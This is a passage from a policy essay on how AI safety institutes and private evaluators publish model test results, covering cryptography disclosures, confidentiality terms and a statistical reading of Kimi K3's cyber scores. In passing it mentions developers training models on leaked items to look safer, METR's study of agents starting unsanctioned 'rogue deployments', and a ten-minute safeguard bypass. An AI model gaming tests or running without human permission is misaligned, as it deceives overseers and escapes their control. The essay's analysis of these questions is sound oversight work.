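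Leaked test items do a different kind of harm. If a published question and its answer end up in a model's training data, the model may answer correctly from memory and look more capable than it is. A developer could also train a model to refuse those exact questions, which would make it look safer than it is. In both cases the government loses a test that experts spent time and money writing. Once testers retire an item, there is little need to keep it private.

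### Pooled scores, named scores and test items

The risk of publishing a result depends on its form. The invented Model A broke into 6 of 20 simulated networks. If the institute pooled its results and reported only that the best models break into 30% of such networks, an attacker would learn that AI is worth trying. If it named Model A, the attacker would also learn which product to try first, but this would save only a little effort because anyone with an account can compare the products on sale. A test item published with its prompts and a record of the run could show the attacker how to break into a network.

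Publishing a named score is only slightly riskier than publishing a pooled one, and much less risky than publishing a test item. UK AISI's decision to leave names out of its pooled report is therefore hard to defend as a way to prevent harm.

Safeguard results that name the system need more care. UK AISI compared the safeguards of two systems, and naming the weaker one would have told malicious users which to use. However, an expert needed only ten minutes to get past its safeguards, and a novice who knew the name would still have lacked the method. The risk seems to justify little more than withholding the name until the developer has improved the safeguards.

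Publishing a high score for an unreleased model could also do harm, because a foreign intelligence service would learn which model to steal. But this risk exists only if the developer has said nothing about the model, and it ends when the model launches.

### Why biological findings stay dangerous for longer

Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous can stay harmful for longer than the details of a software flaw. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines in a day, after which the details are mainly useful to students and defenders. Vaccines and treatments take months or years to develop, and some pathogens have neither. Correct instructions, meanwhile, will be about as accurate in ten years as they are now.

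In 2011 and 2012, scientists argued over whether to publish two studies that had found changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. A US government advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods. Opponents of full publication feared that other laboratories could follow them, while supporters argued that health agencies needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board supported publishing both, voting 12 to 6 on the more disputed one, and the journals published them. The supporters' argument was reasonable, but someone could have briefed the health agencies privately.

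Defenders have one advantage in biology because growing a virus takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as a written plan, whereas attack software often runs as soon as someone downloads it. UK AISI's finding about non-scientists who had an AI model's help measures only plans for recovering a virus, and the institute published it without releasing a plan. The lasting danger comes from protocols, marking schemes and model answers, all of which can be left out when publishing a summary number.

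### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The hardest recent case comes from tests that two companies ran on their own models, but a government institute with the same findings would have faced the same choice about whether to publish. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

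Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

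Anthropic had behaved differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication informed designers without harming defenders.

People were using the weak systems in December, and a flaw in mathematics takes longer to fix than a flaw in a program because nobody can patch it. Every organisation has to replace the method instead. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, and Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Replacement protects only new messages, because spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting it. The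 computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while most people needn't worry that someone will eventually read their shopping history.

A cryptographic attack can therefore stay dangerous for years, like a biological finding, even though people usually class it as a cyber finding. This is a very strong reason to withhold the method. But silence about the need to replace the old systems would also be very harmful, which is presumably why the agencies said anything.

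### What the public learned, and what it had to trust

| Question | Official answer by 5 December | What outsiders worked out or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Rumours had circulated beforehand |
| Which algorithms are weak? | Some in current use, but not the US post-quantum standards | Probably 256-bit elliptic curves |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | No clear answer | Probably not |
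| How practical is an attack? | No immediate threat to the public | Perhaps possible only for a few rich organisations |
| How does it work? | Withheld | No public paper explains it |

Outsiders identified the probable target within hours. The NSA had told operators to look for several methods in their systems, including elliptic curves other than two strong ones, P-384 and P-521. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web, often with a 256-bit curve such as P-256, and omitting P-256 from the exceptions singled it out. The NSA didn't flag RSA, an older method. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded the same day that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, immediately began planning to drop those curves.

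The NSA could hardly have avoided giving this clue, since operators can't replace a method unless someone tells them which one. But it was only a clue, and people interpreted it differently. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) cautioned that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each family, so leaving one out doesn't necessarily mean it is insecure. In posts collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that the firm had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA was affected too. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cited the Financial Times for the opposite view, that RSA was safe.

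By 5 December the rumours were specific enough that Cook (2026) asked, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true. But even int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, acknowledged that no public paper explained what had happened to the curve and that the evidence was hints and second-hand reports.

The public also had to take officials' word that the discovery was real. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC is well qualified to judge such a claim, and its confirmation is more credible than a company's word. But the agency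 had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not describe any independent British check.

Independent experts couldn't fill the gap because, as Soghoian (2026) understood it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, those who knew the details had promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, posted a short statement on 3 December expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian noticed that this confidence seemed to rest on an assessment of separate, theoretical work that Anthropic had published on 30 November, not of the private findings. The public got no clear assurance that the private findings left those standards intact until two days later, when the companies that had made the findings provided one.

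A government's advice to defenders can be a clue to what it knows, and the NSA may be an example. Wang suspects that AI rediscovered a weakness the agency had known about since 2015 or earlier, partly because the agency dropped P-256 from its recommendations that year. This is speculation, and Whitehouse's word "new" counts against it, though an outsider can't tell whether the NSA would have told the British. If Wang is right, the agency's advice had contained a clue to its secret for eleven years.

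### Did the partial disclosure work?

No method had become public by 5 December, so the agencies and companies had protected the most dangerous part of the findings. They were less successful at preventing confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into a rushed upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems.

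Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argued that responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing yet. Some of the early alarm was unfounded, and Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of it came from misreading a computer scientist's prediction that AI companies were sitting on "bombshells". A full official account a few days earlier might have fed the alarm as easily as calmed it. But waiting works best before anyone has raised the alarm, and the NSA did so on 2 December.

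After that, officially naming the affected family of algorithms would probably have done more good than harm. Defenders would have known whether to worry about RSA, and capable attackers had presumably read Valsorda's analysis already. The main argument against naming it is that a rival laboratory would learn from the confirmation where to point its own models, and that kind of hint is more useful now that AI has made the search easier. This argument is somewhat weaker if, as the companies say, two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, because a third may well do so without a hint.

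OpenAI seems to have worried that making such discoveries at all was risky. According to a passage int08h quotes from The Information's 30 November report, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless defended testing for these abilities, because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Defenders can use that time only if someone tells them about the weakness.

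### How much of an evaluation the argument covers

The danger of publication is a good reason to withhold marking schemes and model answers on biological and chemical weapons, possibly permanently. It is also a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks and software flaws until they are fixed, and any test that would reveal secret intelligence. Nearly all of this material is at level 5, full method and data. But level 5 also includes the number of attempts, the computing budget and how error bars were calculated, which usually give an attacker very little.

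A score for a named model seldom adds much to what its developer has already announced. The exceptions are a weakness in safeguards that the developer hasn't fixed and, occasionally, a biological result specific enough to show which step the model can help with. Officials could publish the weakness after a delay and report the biological result as a broader category.

Headline findings are usually safe to publish too, but the cryptography case is an exception. Revealing that a particular cipher, which experts had trusted for decades, has a mathematical weakness could start a race to find it. By contrast, nobody who follows the field would be surprised to learn that a model can break into weak networks. Headline findings are most dangerous when they reveal that something thought impossible can be done, and few results from ordinary evaluations do that.

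Knowing that a test took place and what broad subjects it covered would help an attacker only in rare cases, such as when the test was built on a secret source. Even in this sensitive case, the NSA said that AI companies had found something and roughly what it affected. The risk of helping attackers therefore gives CAISI no obvious reason to withhold a list of the released models it has tested.

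## What do AI developers want kept confidential?

The companies' wishes, unlike the danger of helping attackers, might explain why CAISI hasn't listed the released models it has tested. Developers lend their models voluntarily, so a company that dislikes a report can decline to lend its next model, and officials know this without being threatened.

Governments have little reason to admit to this pressure, so the best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit tester. In early 2026 METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that they plausibly could, but only on a small scale. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its work. It let any company leave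 the project silently, and it objected to redactions that companies wanted only when they seemed fairly important. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

UK AISI made a similar choice when it left model names out of its Trends Report to avoid ranking companies, though it has never cited relationships as a reason. Money probably isn't the main source of the pressure, because METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free computing credit from them. Government institutes are in much the same position. Their public budgets cover staff pay, but they need the companies' help to test an unreleased model.

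### What the companies protect, and for how long

AI developers guard information about unreleased models most closely. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels, and the strictest covers unreleased models, including what they can do, when they will be tested and which developer is involved. Only the researchers doing the work know these details, and they use code names. A rival that knew them could time its own launch to compete, and customers might put off buying the current model. Nearly all of the need for secrecy ends when a model is released, but some models never come out. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations includes some models that were still unreleased in May 2026.

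Model internals stay secret for longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Releasing a model doesn't reveal these details to customers, so they keep their value until rivals catch up. But rivals can learn almost nothing about how a company trained its model from a score for breaking into simulated networks. Confidentiality matters much more when the test is about the company's own research, such as how much AI is speeding it up.

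The design of safeguards needs to stay confidential for as long as the company uses them, which may be through several models, while a finding that a filter failed needs to stay confidential only until the company fixes the weakness.

Customer data should stay private permanently, but evaluations seldom use it because testers mostly write their own tasks. A study of real misuse might use people's conversations with a chatbot as evidence. Even then, testers can usually remove the personal details and still publish the finding.

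Developers' newest reason for wanting confidentiality is their share price. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, according to Fortune, and a bad test result could reduce what investors will pay. Anyone who knew the result early could also trade on it. That is a good reason to release a result to everyone at once, and perhaps to time the release carefully, but not to withhold it, because investors need bad news before they buy and US law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose material risks. There is no public evidence that the offering delayed or changed a government report, and METR published criticism of Anthropic ten days after the filing.

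Companies also worry about leaks from testers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses. The risk of theft is a reason to limit what testers store, but it has little to do with what they publish, since a thief can steal an evaluator's files whether or not the evaluator writes a report.

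### What the British agreements leave out

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs UK AISI, has published memoranda of understanding with three developers. The memoranda are short statements of shared aims, mostly about public services, science and economic growth.

| Company | Published | What it offers on testing and security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks |
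| OpenAI | July 2025 | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for UK AISI |

None of DSIT's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specifies who owns the test results, who reviews a draft, who may redact it or what happens if the two sides disagree. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) are voluntary and not legally binding. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) lasts 36 months and requires a separate agreement before the parties process any personal data, but it has no equivalent clause for test results.

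All three also state that they don't affect binding agreements, which leaves room for separate confidentiality contracts. Such contracts probably exist, because a company would be unwise to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off under a non-binding document. But the government has published no such contract, so the terms that matter most for publication remain unknown.

Google DeepMind signed a second memorandum, on joint research with UK AISI. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises joint publications but doesn't include the memorandum's text. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists the main research subjects as the monitoring of models' reasoning, models' emotional effects on people, and their economic effects. Cyberattacks and biological weapons aren't on the list, so the joint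 publications may never include a named test of a dangerous capability.

Isaac and Larter also wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. So a lack of testing can't explain why UK AISI's named evaluations include no Google model.

### Are the American agreements cooperative research agreements?

American agencies often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Federal law protects the trade secrets a company supplies under a CRADA and lets the agency withhold commercially valuable results of the joint work for up to five years. If CAISI's testing agreements were CRADAs, these rules would partly explain why more information about the testing is not public.

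No public evidence shows that CAISI's agreements with AI developers are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). NIST called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, and a spokesperson used the same term for the renegotiated versions in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST called the new deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only "agreements". The label "memorandum" doesn't prove that CAISI is free to publish, since a CRADA or a confidentiality contract can accompany a memorandum. But the public evidence doesn't justify assuming that the five-year confidentiality protection available under a CRADA applies.

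The May announcement covers access, information-sharing and testing in classified environments. Like the British memoranda, it does not address ownership, review, redaction or disputes. The original terms evidently allowed some publication, because the named reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 appeared under them. NIST said the terms were renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. It is unknown whether the companies also won stricter confidentiality.

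No published procedure settles disagreements between a company and an institute over a draft. An institute with no binding duty of confidence could publish anyway, and the company could stop supplying models. Both sides have good reason to avoid this, and that probably favours the company, because an unpublished report does it no harm.

Developers also control another route to publication, the safety documents for their own models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with the UK and US institutes and reported outside testers' findings in these documents "where possible and relevant", with OpenAI itself deciding what is relevant.

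### Does criticism cost an institute its access?

If an institute insists on publishing everything, companies may send it fewer models, or send them later and with less help. If it promises to keep its findings confidential, it may see every model but tell the public nothing. Companies can still fix the weaknesses it finds, but users can't use a private report to choose a safer product, and voters can't tell whether the government ignored the report.

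How bad this trade-off is depends on how companies react to criticism, and the public cases are fairly encouraging. The British and American institutes reported in 2024 that testers could routinely bypass Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic kept working with both. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before.

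METR criticised Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but the published version still included this criticism.

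UK AISI's account of its July 2026 incident is a harder case. The institute attributed most of the agents' actions against outsiders to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and in September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it until after release. The White House asked American developers that month to make the British wait, which is a simpler explanation for the delay than retaliation. In December Anthropic was still telling Parliament that it valued its work with UK AISI.

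These cases show that Anthropic, at least, can tolerate being criticized by name. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because Anthropic markets itself partly on safety and might lose more by breaking with a critic than by tolerating one. The sample is also biased, because a report that a company managed to stop would leave no public trace. METR, for example, had agreed that any of the four companies in its pilot could withdraw without public notice.

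### The terms that private evaluators got

By late 2026 some private evaluators had clearer publication rights than the government institutes could cite. Anthropic's agreement with METR changed considerably within a few weeks. Anthropic could veto publication of a review released on 20 October, or remove any passage from it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement on 15 October.

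Under the new arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

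| Evaluator | Can the company stop or delay publication? | What can the company remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, review of 20 October 2026 | Yes, it could veto it | Anything |
| METR, pilot with four companies | No, but it could leave before approving the use of its information | Its own non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Some sensitive information |
| OpenAI's four assessors | It can request a delay | Confidential information |
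| UK AISI and CAISI | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished |

The first large test of the Anthropic arrangement suggests that redactions made for a narrow purpose can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect information that could speed up other developers.

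The company had less formal control in the November assessment than in the October review, but it took out much more. One explanation is that the October review relied entirely on a report Anthropic had already written, while the November assessment drew on internal data. An evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out, so deeper access can lead to a better-founded conclusion that outsiders find harder to check.

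Readers can at least tell how much is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is an improvement on the 2024 joint reports, in which UK AISI wrote that it was not publishing its biology findings but didn't explain why. METR had also seen the full version of an earlier Anthropic report, and METR (2025) judged that the company's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. A check like that makes it harder for a company to hide embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret.

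The Commons committee that had examined British AI safety has since run into the limits of these rights. On 27 November it wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". In the letter, White didn't mention the share offering or suggest a private reading for the committee, which would have protected most of the company's secrets if members could be trusted not to leak them.

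The OpenAI terms have two weaknesses. First, each assessor works within an agreed scope, so the company has a say in which questions get asked. Second, a delay is useful when it gives the company a fixed period to repair a flaw, but repeated requests for delay could become a veto in practice. An assessor can refuse a request, but may be less likely to do so if it hopes for another contract. OpenAI has at least accepted some independence, describing its outside testing as open-ended work in which the evaluators apply their own methods.

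### If testing became compulsory

A legal duty to submit models, which the Commons committee favours and the British government has rejected, would remove the developers' strongest source of influence. Officials could then decide on the merits whether to publish a score, and could more easily treat every company alike.

Forcing companies to share information with the government wouldn't guarantee its publication, though. A company that can't refuse to hand over its secrets has a stronger claim to legal protection for them, and lawmakers might respond with a broad duty of confidentiality. The government could then see everything and publish less than UK AISI does now. A law meant to inform the public would therefore need to cover publication as well as access.

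Legal orders might also make the tests worse. Anthropic has voluntarily given government testers much more than the model itself, whereas a company under legal orders might supply only what the law named and have its lawyers answer the questions. Parliament could require companies to provide design documents and versions of their models without safeguards, but it would struggle to make engineers volunteer that the testers have missed something.

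Compelling developers would probably work better in the US, where most of the leading ones are based, than in Britain, where a company could respond by launching there late or not at all. In either country, a test that could block a product would give the developer more reason to fight an unfavourable finding and the public more reason to see it.

### The objection that the tests aren't standardised

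The business magazine Raconteur reports, without quoting either company, that Anthropic and OpenAI have both objected to the British and American institutes using different tests. The objection is reasonable. In the joint report on o1, for example, the American and British cyber scores came from different tasks, so comparing them reveals very little, but a headline based on one of them could still hurt a company's sales.

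But this is a better reason to publish the method, which would explain the difference, than to withhold the score. Two different tests are also useful because it is harder for a developer to tune a model to pass both, and a result that appears in both is less likely to be due to the particular questions asked. Developers' own tests aren't standardised either, which was one of Britain's reasons for creating its institute.

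Governments have made some effort to align their tests, though agreements to share practices are still far from a common test. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* announced that the two countries would develop tests jointly. Their institutes assessed China's Kimi K3 together in 2026. Britain also agreed in May 2026 to share best practices for testing with Australia's new institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

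A common test may also be premature for some risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A standard test chosen now could be a bad one. Cotra also argued that safety standards can't develop while people have to rely on opaque judgment. If so, the inconsistency developers cite as an objection is a reason for disclosure, since outsiders need to see today's tests to improve them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise said that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter, not only access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

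The objection is strongest where a score has legal or commercial consequences. A government that wanted to rank companies, or block the release of models that score above some threshold, should give every model the same tasks, number of attempts and computing budget. Neither institute ranks companies or blocks releases today, and a report that a named model broke into 6 of 20 networks under stated conditions can be fair even if other models were tested differently.

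## What do outside researchers find when evaluations are published?

The joint British and American assessment of China's Kimi K3 is unusually easy for outsiders to check, because anyone can now download the model and one of the two tests was already public. Its main conclusion, that Kimi K3 is well behind the best American models at hacking, has held up fairly well. But several of its numbers are less certain than they look, and readers can work out why only because the institutes published them.

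### What the institutes tested

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to make it downloadable by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July and revised it on 12 August. NIST called the results preliminary and said Kimi K3's "hosting setup" had limited the institutes to a selection of their cyber tests, but it did not describe the setup.

One test was *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 steps. The first steps only require running the flawed code, and the next few require making it crash. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses.

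The other test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network with which UK AISI had already tested Mythos Preview. The institutes gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. NIST rounds the ExploitBench scores in its text, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact figures from the institutes' chart.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
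|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, but they gave no count of refusals. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the assessment can't show whether Kimi K3 is easier to misuse than the American products people buy.

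Researchers' findings may also depend on who hosts the model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with a copy on another company's servers, which had none. But the model's reasoning was on in the first setup and off in the second, so readers can't attribute a difference to the filter alone.

### What a reader can check

Generality Labs' *ExploitBench*, an outside version of the test that runs on UK AISI's Inspect software, awards one point for each step and all 16 points for full code execution. If the institutes scored it the same way, Kimi K3's 32.2% means it averaged about five steps per task, the number needed to reach the flawed code and make it crash.

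The same rule shows where the American models gained their lead. They finished 20 of the 41 tasks, which accounts for about 49 of their 76 percentage points. The other 27 points must have come from the remaining 21 tasks, which means they completed just over half the steps on the tasks they didn't finish. Kimi K3 finished none of the tasks and completed about a third of the steps across all 41. So the American models led on earlier steps as well as on the final, hardest one.

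In the original paper, Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts of 300 turns per flaw, with each turn consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 achieved it on none in the main test and on one when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. The institutes' average of 20 is higher than either result. The institutes may have tested newer models, allowed more attempts, or benefited from switching off the safeguards. NIST's text doesn't name the leading American models or state the limits for ExploitBench, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

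Outside tests broadly support the ranking. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the commercial testing company Irregular, describes running the company's own copy of the model on three sets of tasks. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, none of which GLM-5.2 had completed, but it completed none of the harder research tasks on real software. Irregular concluded that the strongest closed models still had a clear advantage. These results are useful support because Irregular used different tasks from the governments. They aren't entirely independent, since Irregular has worked with UK AISI on testing methods. Irregular also gave no success rates, so its conclusion is harder to check than the governments'.

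Outsiders can also read too much into a published score. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit an American accusation that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would pick up general skills but learn little about exploits. This explanation is possible, but a model would get the same scores if its developer had put little effort into its hacking skills, and GLM-5.2 scored even lower.

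### What one success in ten means

Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, but its true success rate could be much lower or higher than 10%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. The simplest formula works badly here, because with one success in ten it gives a range of about −9% to 29%, and a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *p* as the observed rate (0.1), *n* as the number of attempts (10) and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the calculation is:

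centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.1 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.211

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × √(0.0090 + 0.0096) / 1.384 = 0.193

The interval runs from 0.211 − 0.193 to 0.211 + 0.193, or about 2% to 40%. If the institutes repeated the ten-attempt test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. This is reasonable if each attempt starts on a fresh copy of the network, but attempts can affect each other, as in UK AISI's incident that July, when later agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. The interval also accounts only for chance variation, not for a time limit that cut promising runs short or for differences between the simulation and a real company.

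The difference between 2% and 40% matters a great deal to someone worried about attacks. An attacker who could try ten times would succeed at least once about 17% of the time at the bottom of the range and 99% of the time at the top. Headlines are too short to convey this range. The Decoder reported in its headline that Kimi K3 trailed American models "by a wide margin", while TechInformed led with the one success in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Both headlines are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would be either reassured or alarmed.

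The comparison with American models is also less certain than "1 against 6" makes it look. Six successes in ten gives an interval of about 31% to 83%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's. If the two models were equally good and had seven successes between them, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen about 6% of the time. For the comparison with the model that succeeded seven times, the figure is about 2%.

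The average step reached is better evidence of a gap because it also uses information from failed attempts. TechInformed notes that the steps aren't equal units of work, since later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The gap between step 17 and step 28.5 is therefore probably larger than it looks. The zero on ExploitBench is also more reliable than the one in ten because it comes from 41 tasks, though the same formula still gives an upper limit of about 9% on the success rate for similar flaws.

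### Did the computing limit hold Kimi K3 back?

The most common technical complaint, which security specialists and others made on online forums, was that the institutes had stopped Kimi K3 too early. They argued that the model works through problems at length and probably reached the 100-million-token limit while still making progress. Some added that the limit counted text the model was re-reading, which would leave fewer than 100 million tokens for new text.

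Some evidence suggests that Kimi K3 needs a lot of tokens compared with its American rivals, though fewer than its predecessor. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, observed that all its benchmark scores came from running at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. Willison (2026) quotes a finding by the testing company Artificial Analysis that Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than the previous Kimi model.

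UK AISI's own research gives the critics a good deal of help. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had already concluded, in work with Irregular, that testers need large token budgets to understand recent models. That summer, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that:

- about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks became solvable only with 10 million tokens or more
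- no model had finished "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million
- raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could do reliably from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

UK AISI concluded that a model's score is only a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops, and that testers should publish a curve showing how performance changes with the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the academic paper behind this work by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, so the problem isn't limited to hacking. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because a model can run code to test it but can't check medical advice in the same way.

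The token limit may well have made Kimi K3 look less capable than it is, but it is much less clear that it exaggerated the gap with the American models. Those models faced a limit too, and UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a higher limit might have helped the American models at least as much as Kimi K3.

Two other results count against the critics. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the closed models that performed most like them, and the matches stayed the same when the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models on ExploitBench, including Kimi K3's predecessor, had widely varying amounts of budget left when they got stuck.

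Results depend on the tools around a model as well as on the budget. In Lee and Brumley's tests, reminders during the run increased the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 could build the basic components of an exploit, from 13 to 22, but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 16 to 8. In its July post on open-weight models, UK AISI had acknowledged that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what they can do because it made no special effort to adapt the setup to them. The joint assessment doesn't include such a warning, although it may have underestimated Kimi K3 for the same reason.

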